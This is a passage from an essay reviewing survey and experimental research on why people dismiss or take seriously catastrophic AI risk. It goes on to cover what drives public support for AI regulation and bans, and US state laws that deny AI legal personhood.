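The 5 percent who thought AI was not capable of causing harm, about 17 people, best fit the idea that belief in human uniqueness leads people to dismiss AI risk. One wrote, "I don't think that AI can have consciousness", and another thought AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over because it does not "experience actual emotion". Others in this group were talking about existing systems, which one described as "at an infant level of understanding", and people can hold that view without believing in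 human uniqueness.

Comments about control are harder to interpret. "It will only do as programed" could express a belief that only humans have free will, or just the respondent's understanding of how software works. If we count all of these comments, the two themes together cover at most 14 percent of those who disagreed, or about 4 percent of everyone surveyed.

Belief in human uniqueness may still matter more than these figures suggest. The researchers coded only what people explicitly wrote, so someone who thought that machines have no will, but wrote only that AI would never cause extinction, did not count under "not capable". Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know why they hold an opinion and may give reasons they thought of afterwards. The figures could therefore also overstate the belief's influence, since a person who is calm about AI for no particular reason might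 say that it is only a program.

The wording of the statement probably explains much of the 36 percent. It compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to the comparison. Some of them might support strict rules for AI anyway.

People's reasons for dismissing AI risk may also have changed since 2023. One respondent was unconcerned because Siri could not reliably take dictation. Better technology weakens objections like this without weakening the objection that no machine can be conscious. People who dismiss the risk now may mention AI's lack of a mind more often, though this is a guess until someone repeats the survey.

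Even among experts, confidence in human control of AI varies with their knowledge of AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 41 percent of AI experts who were less familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always just turn off the AI, compared with 15 percent of those familiar with it. Learning about the problem may reduce confidence, or people who already worry may be more likely to study it, and neither explanation requires a belief about human uniqueness.

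### Not thinking about AI at all

Some people who seem to dismiss AI risk may just not have thought about it. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to name, without a list to choose from, the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, the researchers estimated that 58 percent of British adults would name climate change, 42 percent nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37 percent pandemics and 25 percent cosmic events such as asteroids. Only 9 percent would name AI, about the same as natural disasters (10 percent).

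In a 2023 YouGov poll, 17 percent of respondents picked AI from a list of causes. The researchers suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may worry that naming it would look silly. YouGov's respondents also seem to have picked fewer causes each, so the contrast is probably greater than the difference between the two percentages.

Respondents could name only three likely causes of extinction, so someone who ranked AI fourth would have left it out without dismissing the risk. In an earlier American survey by the same group, the median respondent put the chance of extinction from AI before 2100 at about 15 percent, though the most common answer was about 1 percent. When Quinnipiac asked Americans about AI directly in autumn 2026, 73 percent were concerned that it could threaten human survival.

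In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer other reasons why warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public action. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate compounding growth, and don't see how the warnings relate to their own lives. The four researchers work for campaign and policy groups, which have an interest in finding messages that mobilise people, but these explanations are plausible and don't involve human uniqueness.

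Personality and social life may also play a part. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of 402 US residents that Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano ran in June 2023. Most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". People who were more agreeable, more socially confident or more familiar with technology had more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact, while lonelier and more neurotic people had less favourable ones. The researchers did not examine how belief in human uniqueness related to these views.

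### Expecting a clever machine to be a good one

People can also dismiss AI risk because they think highly of machines. Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 people in the UK on whether people expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral. Many AI safety researchers think this expectation is unsafe because they accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If so, a machine could become much more intelligent without coming to care about people.

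One of their pilot studies comes closest to an experiment on whether belief in human uniqueness leads people to dismiss AI risk. Participants read one of two accounts of what experts supposedly think. In one, AI would probably become far more intelligent than any human. In the other, AI "could never become smart in the way we are", and chatbots only repeat words without understanding them. The second account is a form of belief in human uniqueness, applied to intelligence. The study used 331 people's answers to measure how each account affected their expectations of AI in the near future.

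| Average rating | AI will never match humans | AI will surpass humans |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence compared with a human (−3 to 3) | −0.78 | 1.78 |
| Morality compared with a human (−3 to 3) | −1.65 | −1.16 |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.80 |
| Danger (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 5.08 |

People who read that AI would never match humans considered it less dangerous than those who read the other account did (*d* = 0.70), as the dismissal path predicts. But the two accounts also differed in how capable AI would become, and a weak machine is less dangerous than a strong one whatever people believe about minds. The experiment did not include an account in which machines become brilliant but never conscious. That is the account to test, and many people believe it.

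The effect of intelligence on perceived danger was also inconsistent across the studies. In the next pilot, with 374 people, an imaginary system called OmegaAI seemed slightly less dangerous when it was intelligent enough to identify a promising vaccine (4.07 against 4.39). The result was statistically inconclusive, and finding a vaccine is reassuring in itself. In two later studies that described intelligence in general terms, it had no effect on perceived danger. In another, an AI seemed slightly less dangerous after it suddenly became far more intelligent (*d* = 0.17), but when Myers and Everett asked a new group directly how such a change would affect danger, people expected danger to increase (*d* = 0.46).

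The inconsistency makes sense if a more intelligent AI seems both more able to do harm and less inclined to. In the later studies, the researchers told participants that intelligence meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had. They asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding moral norms, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. Participants expected a more intelligent AI to have more of both. After the sudden increase in intelligence, perceived moral motivation rose by about one standard deviation for the AI and about half that for a human who had taken a pill with the same effect. In the final study, people who expected a larger rise in moral motivation expected a smaller increase in danger. Expecting a larger rise in moral competence made no such difference.

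Some philosophers would agree with these participants. Socrates argued that nobody knowingly does wrong, and some modern philosophers hold that any rational agent who recognises a moral reason will be motivated by it. Myers and Everett offer psychopaths, who can understand moral norms well without caring about them, as a counterexample. They also note that more capable AI systems currently tend to agree more with human moral judgments, but attribute this largely to the safety training that developers give them. People who trust a system because it is clever may therefore be right about today's products but wrong about a system without this training.

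One person may dismiss AI risk because they think machines have no minds and so can't want to harm us, while another dismisses it because they think a superior mind would be too wise to harm us. A survey with questions only about risk would record the same answer from both. If both views are common, belief in human uniqueness could be widespread among people who dismiss AI risk and still predict dismissal poorly.

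### Fear of what machines lack

Someone who agrees with one of Giger's statements, that no machine will ever have morality, can't take comfort in the idea that a clever machine will be good. That person may fear AI because they expect it to become powerful without a conscience. This fear comes from the machine's difference from humans, whereas identity threat comes from its similarity to them.

For *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people, 500 from each country. Participants rated how much good doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists need eight traits, including warmth, fairness and intelligence, and how far AI could ever have these traits. They feared AI more in jobs where they saw a larger mismatch between the traits needed and the traits AI could have.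 For example, a person who thinks that judges must be fair and that AI can't be fair will tend to fear AI judges. The researchers did not ask about extinction, but their results show that people may fear AI more because they think it can't have human qualities.

This may also help explain why people in the 2023 safety survey who saw more mind in large language models saw less existential risk from AI, which seems to contradict the dismissal path. Nine of the 14 capacities in the mind score belong to the group about thinking and getting on with people, and some of these, such as upholding human values, describe good behaviour. Only three belong to the group about self-direction, which might make a machine dangerous. A high score therefore mostly means that respondents think language models are capable and well behaved, which gives them little reason to fear the models more. Pauketat and colleagues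 related perceived risk to the whole score, but relating it to the three self-direction capacities alone would better test the dismissal path.

### Headlines about catastrophe

The most common objection to the 2023 statement was that other problems matter more. Some critics similarly argue that extinction warnings distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that tested this with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. One group read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style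 of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in content but not tone.

Headlines about AI catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly (by 0.18 and 0.12, though the second increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests). In every group of the third experiment, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

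One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but notes that they leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding or regulators' attention.

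In these experiments, five headlines also made people take catastrophic risk a little more seriously, so at least some of the scepticism is not fixed. This fits better with people not having thought much about the risk than with their being convinced that machines are harmless. But Hoes and Gilardi did not measure belief in human uniqueness, so we can't tell whether people who hold that belief changed their views less than others. The headlines may have worked mainly on people who had no strong view.

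### The missing study

No published study appears to have tested directly whether human exceptionalism, or belief in human uniqueness alone, predicts dismissal of catastrophic AI risk. The closest is the small seventh study by Giger and colleagues, which linked belief in human uniqueness to seeing more danger in humanlike robots. This is some evidence that the belief makes people more alarmed rather than more dismissive, but the study did not ask about catastrophe.

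In the most relevant experiment, by De Freitas and colleagues, a professor's argument for or against robot consciousness made no significant difference to how much of a threat people thought robots posed to jobs and safety. If people commonly reasoned that a machine without consciousness is harmless, those who heard that robots could never be conscious should have felt safer. But participants were imagining robots that serve food and keep people company, which few people would expect to end civilisation whether or not they were conscious.

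A better test would borrow from this experiment and the OmegaAI studies. All participants would read that AI will soon outperform people at nearly every task. Half would also read that no machine can ever be conscious, and the other half that machines might be. The researchers would measure perceived self-direction, identity threat and perceived risk, and ask those who see little risk to choose between several reasons, including that AI cannot want anything, that people will always be able to switch it off, that a very intelligent AI would be good, and that the danger is too far away to worry about.

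## What turns perceived threat into support for regulation

People who think AI is dangerous may still not want the government to regulate it, because they expect regulators to do a bad job or trust AI companies to deal with the danger themselves. Surveys can show how much perceived danger matters compared with these beliefs. It is harder to establish whether making AI seem more dangerous also makes people want more rules, and experiments have so far supported this less than surveys have.

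### Risk and trust

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed responses from 1,098 adults in the safety-focused AIMS survey of mid-2023. They distinguished softer rules, which would slow AI development through public campaigns or government regulation, from stronger ones, which would ban AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train such AI, and sentient AI.

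The researchers measured perceived risk by averaging responses to four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations. They also measured trust in governments, in the companies that develop AI, and in AI systems such as chatbots and robots.

They used seemingly unrelated regressions, a method that estimates two equations together and lets their errors correlate. This fits because a person who supports bans more than the model predicts will probably also support a slowdown more than it predicts. Since both equations have the same predictors, the coefficients match those from two ordinary regressions, but the method allows a formal comparison of coefficients across the equations.

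The table gives the standardised coefficients before and after the researchers added perceived risk to the model. Both versions control for age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI.

| Predictor | Slowing AI: trust only | Slowing AI: trust and risk | Bans: trust only | Bans: trust and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in governments | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (n.s.) |
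| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

Perceived risk is by far the strongest predictor. A person one standard deviation above average on it, and average on everything else, would score almost one point higher on support for bans on the seven-point scale. Perceived risk correlates at 0.60 with support for slowing AI and 0.64 with support for bans, so by itself it accounts for 36 and 41 percent of the variation. All the trust measures and demographics add only 10 and 5 percentage points.

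Support for a slowdown and support for a ban on superhuman AI differ mainly in how they relate to trust in AI companies. People who trusted these companies were less keen on a slowdown even when they saw as much risk as others did. They were also less keen on a ban, but that difference disappeared once perceived risk was held constant. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies matters for bans mostly because it makes AI seem less risky. People may also see a slowdown as interference with firms that are doing a decent job, and a ban as a question of whether anyone should build superhuman AI.

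I would not make much of the distinction between soft and strong rules, though.

The researchers define softer rules as ones without direct enforcement, yet two of the three statements about slowing AI mention government regulation. Support for slowing AI and support for bans also correlate at 0.64, or about 0.82 after correcting for the scales' imperfect reliability. Respondents therefore seem to have treated the two as nearly the same.

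Bullock and colleagues conclude that people with higher trust in government favour regulation, but this holds only when comparing people with the same levels of trust in companies and in AI systems. Without those controls, the government measure has almost no relation to support for slowing AI (*r* = −0.05) or for bans (−0.01). Two of its three questions are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Answers to the third, about how much people trust governments, correlate negatively with support for both (−0.28 and −0.20). People who trust governments tend to trust companies and AI too, and so see less need for rules.

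### Values, benefits and jobs

Perceived risk may itself depend on a person's broader outlook. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 US adults in spring 2021, along with 425 students who had just finished an AI course in an online computer science master's programme at Georgia Tech. They measured four values:

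- **Individualism**, the view that people should secure their own well-being without interference from society.
- **Egalitarianism**, a preference for more equality between groups.
- **Risk aversion** in everyday life.
- **Techno-scepticism**, discomfort with new technology and suspicion of the people behind it.

The team fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions in which researchers decide in advance which variables can influence others. In this model, values and demographics could influence how much benefit people saw in AI, and all of these could influence whether people wanted AI to be used, carefully managed, or regulated by the government.

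The full model explained 20 percent of the variation in support for government regulation. Removing the paths from the four values reduced this to 8 percent, while removing the paths from perceived benefit reduced it only to 19 percent. Perceived benefit strongly predicted support for using AI, but people who expect AI to do a lot of good may want rules for it as much as anyone else. The students expected far more personal benefit than the public did (by 1.04 points on a five-point scale), yet the two groups' support for government regulation was almost identical (a difference of 0.02).

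This does not contradict Bullock and colleagues, because seeing little benefit in AI is different from seeing danger in it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did not measure perceived risk separately. Their techno-scepticism scale probably captured some of it, since one of its statements is that technology has become "dangerous and unmanageable". They also assumed that values shape opinions about AI and not the other way round. That is plausible for a trait like individualism, but less so for techno-scepticism, which news about AI could easily increase.

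Question wording may explain another difference between the surveys. In the 2021 survey, older and more conservative people were warier of using AI but less supportive of government regulation. In the 2023 survey, older people were more supportive of slowing AI and of bans, and conservatives were more supportive of bans before the researchers controlled for trust and risk. A conservative may dislike the phrase "government regulation" and still want a global ban on superhuman AI. Opinion may also have changed after the release of ChatGPT.

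Self-interest could also explain support for regulation, without any beliefs about minds or human nature. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) told participants how technology would affect either routine or white-collar jobs, and compared them with a placebo group. They expected people to favour regulation more after reading about effects on jobs, especially jobs like their own. The average effects were modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly. Perhaps people who knew less did not see how the information applied to them.

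### What is left for human uniqueness

Neither Bullock and colleagues nor O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured belief in human uniqueness, and Heinrich and Witko's experiment was about jobs. The published results still give some idea of how much the belief could affect support for regulation.

Bullock and colleagues' full model leaves 54 percent of the variation unexplained. Judging by the reliability of the two scales, a little over a fifth of the variation is probably measurement error, which leaves about a third for factors the model omits. The errors in the two equations also correlate at 0.37, so something outside the model makes the same people favour both a slowdown and bans. It could be a belief about humans, but it could equally be general caution or dislike of the technology industry.

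Belief in human uniqueness could also affect support by raising perceived risk, in which case it would matter without explaining any additional variation. In Giger and colleagues' small study, the belief correlated at 0.28 with seeing danger in humanlike robots. If the same correlation held for AI in general, and each standard deviation of perceived risk raised support for bans by 0.59 standard deviations, then each standard deviation of the belief would raise support by 0.28 × 0.59, or about 0.17 standard deviations. That is slightly more than the coefficient for trust in governments. But the plausible range for Giger's correlation is 0.03 to 0.49, so the effect could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.29.

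The 2023 survey has some of the data needed for a better estimate. It asked whether AIs should be subservient to humans, a belief close to human priority, but Bullock and colleagues did not use the answers as a predictor. The answers had no clear relation to perceived risk, so if this belief affects support for bans, it probably does so by another route. The data are public, and anyone could add the statement to the regressions.

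### Why experiments barely move support for bans

The coefficient of 0.59 is the weakest part of that calculation because it comes from a survey taken at one time. In the Corion experiments, Pauketat and colleagues found a similar link between perceived harm and support for bans, but describing Corion as autonomous significantly raised only perceived harm, not support for bans.

Part of the explanation is that any effect on bans would have been small. For each experiment that varied autonomy, the table lists the expected effect on bans, which is the effect on harm multiplied by the correlation. The observed effects for Experiments 3 and 4 come from the published *F* statistics, which show an effect's size but not its direction.

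| Experiment | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm (*d*) | Correlation between harm and bans | Expected effect on bans (*d*) | Observed effect on bans (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.06, either way |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.06 | under 0.01, either way |

Weighted by sample size, the average expected effect across the three experiments is about 0.08. The average observed effect is between −0.01 and 0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.08 in each direction. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than the correlation implies, but even if the observed effect in Experiment 3 was negative, the data only just rule out the implied effect. Detecting an effect of 0.08 reliably would take about 4,900 people, twice as many as the three experiments had together.

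The weak manipulation explains much of the puzzle. A few paragraphs about one fictional assistant changed opinions of AI in general only slightly, and any effect on support for regulation would be even smaller.

A shared general attitude may explain some of the rest. A person who dislikes AI may agree both that it is harmful and that it should be banned, even if neither opinion causes the other. In the 2023 survey, however, the relation between perceived risk and support for bans fell only from a correlation of 0.64 to a coefficient of 0.59 after controlling for trust in AI systems and other variables. If general dislike fully explained the relation, the drop should have been much larger, though trust is an imperfect measure of general liking. Some people also tend to agree with any statement, which could inflate the correlation because agreement indicates concern in every statement about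 risk and bans. This tendency probably matters little, because the slowdown scale includes a reversed statement and still correlates at 0.60 with perceived risk.

Support for the bans in these studies also had room to rise. In the 2021 and 2023 waves of the AIMS survey, which Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025) analysed together in *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, it averaged 4.62 out of 7, about 1.4 standard deviations below the top of the scale. Support for guardrails may have less room to rise, since nine in ten Americans already want them in polls.

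In the same data, support for bans correlated at 0.47 with perceived threat and at −0.12 with how much mind people saw in existing AIs. The autonomous Corion seemed more threatening and seemed to have more of a mind. If perceived threat raises support for bans and seeing a mind slightly lowers it, the description's two effects would partly cancel out.

The bans were poorly suited to the threat of a disobedient assistant. Opposition to robotics research did rise when Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck showed people disobedient robots, perhaps because stopping the research would stop those robots. A fairer test would combine a stronger warning with a policy aimed at the danger it describes.

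### Forecasts for a world with sentient AI

Besides support for bans, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis studied what people expect to happen. The 2,401 respondents imagined a future in which sentient AIs were widespread and rated six statements about it from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings, with standardised coefficients for perceived mind and perceived threat.

| In this future, to what extent… | Average | Perceived mind (β) | Perceived threat (β) |
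|---|---|---|---|
| do people use AIs as research subjects | 3.43 | 0.21 | 0.02 (n.s.) |
| do people exploit AIs for their labour | 3.25 | 0.15 | 0.04 (n.s.) |
| is it important to reduce the share of unhappy AIs | 3.05 | 0.20 | 0.03 (n.s.) |
| is AI welfare an important social issue | 2.94 | 0.20 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| is advocacy for AI rights necessary | 2.93 | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| do people treat AIs cruelly | 2.79 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

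People who saw more mind in existing AIs gave higher ratings to all six statements. Perceived threat predicted only two of them, and weakly. People who felt more threatened expected slightly more cruelty towards AIs and saw slightly less need to defend AI rights. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people who feel threatened may be dismissing the moral status of future AIs.

Respondents who saw more mind in AI expected both more exploitation and more concern for AI welfare. They may think that sentient AIs would suffer and that people would then campaign for them. But all six forecasts correlate positively with one another (between 0.41 and 0.80), and both the forecasts and the mind ratings used sliding scales, so the pattern could also come from some respondents moving every slider further to the right.

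People who feel more threatened by AI are more likely to want it banned, but how threatened they feel is only weakly related to what they think life would be like for sentient AIs. The opinions that predict people's policy views on AI's dangers therefore differ from those that predict concern about its treatment.

### Bans on creating sentient AI

One person might support a ban on sentient AI for fear of a machine with desires of its own, and another for fear of creating a being that suffers. Bullock and colleagues took the idea for their ban questions partly from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who proposed a moratorium on synthetic phenomenology, or artificial conscious experience, because of the risk of artificial suffering.

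Most public support for banning sentient AI seems to come from perceived threat rather than concern for AI welfare. In the 2021 and 2023 data, people who supported bans felt more threatened by AI, but they were slightly less likely to expect AI welfare to be an important issue (*r* = −0.11) or advocacy for AI rights to be necessary (*r* = −0.14). The ban score also covers AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, so the correlations may differ for a ban on sentient AI alone.

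Belief in human uniqueness doesn't clearly lead people to support or oppose the ban. A person certain that machines can never feel may oppose it as pointless, or support it because they lose nothing by it and it expresses something they care about. Nobody has asked supporters which danger they have in mind, though a single follow-up question would be enough to find out.

### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

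Several US states have written a position on AI's legal status into law. Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) lists three such laws enacted and six more bills introduced by 29 June 2026. Lawmakers have given very different reasons for these measures.

| State | Status | Reasons lawmakers gave |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Human dignity, legal confusion |
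| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | A clear definition of a person |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 | Companies should not be able to blame AI |
| Ohio | Pending in June 2026 | Humans bear God's image |
| Washington | Pending in June 2026 | Opposition to legal rights for nature |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Tennessee | Pending in June 2026 | |

Kentucky may join them. James reported in September that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic representative, was introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability (*Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

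Utah's law governs only how the state treats AI, while Ohio's bill would also write a factual claim about AI into law. Utah Legislature's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* bars government bodies in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, land, bodies of water and other nonhuman things. It does not address whether AI can feel. Ohio's bill would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood, marriage, owning property and leading a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page shows the bill in committee, with no vote by the full House.

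Legislators have tied some of these measures to beliefs about humans. Ohio's sponsor, asked how he could be sure that AI would never develop inner experience, answered "imago dei", the doctrine that humans are made in God's image, which grounds human uniqueness in religion. For *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Kalantry (2025) reviewed the history of the Idaho and Utah laws and contacted legislators. Tammy Nichols of Idaho had said that "we don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences", which sounds like identity threat. She later wrote to Kalantry that natural rights are rooted in "human dignity and the Creator", and also warned of legal confusion.

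Utah's Representative Brooks had a different view, telling Kalantry that AI might eventually show human-like features but would still not be a person. In the legislature, he had argued that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". His argument doesn't depend on machines lacking any capacity, so it is closer to Williams's idea that being human matters in itself than to belief in human uniqueness.

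Kalantry concludes that lawmakers in both states treat human genetics as the test of personhood, and objects that both states still count corporations as persons. Kalantry agrees that AI should not be a legal person today, but on practical grounds, because someone injured by an AI with that status might be able to sue only the AI, which has no money, and not the company that built it.

Liability seems to be an important motive for lawmakers too. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, has said AI should have no more rights than a hammer and companies should not be able to shift liability for accidents onto it, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should regulate*. A legislator could vote for the bill for the second reason alone while believing that AI might one day be conscious. Other lawmakers were hardly thinking about AI.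 Washington's bill came three months after voters in Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights, and the bill's sponsor described it as a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". The bill mentions AI alongside weather and atmospheric gases, in a list copied from Utah's law.

These statements are weak evidence about the public because they come from a handful of legislators, some of whom were explaining a vote years later. Only 38 percent of Americans in the 2023 AIMS survey supported legal rights for sentient AI, so the laws probably match majority opinion. But no published poll appears to have measured both people's views of the laws and their belief in human uniqueness.

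According to The Regulatory Review, none of the laws denying AI personhood expires or requires lawmakers to reconsider if the science changes. Rost proposes adding a ten-year limit, or a mandatory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that scientific understanding of AI's mental states has materially changed. Marta, who is certain that machines feel nothing but thinks equal pain matters equally, could support both the law and the review, since she expects the review to find nothing and would want to know if she were wrong. Tomás, who suspects that machines might feel but puts humans first anyway, could support the same law and see no reason for a review. A poll that asked about both the law and the review would help separate people who deny AI personhood because of what they think AI is from those who deny it because AI isn't human.
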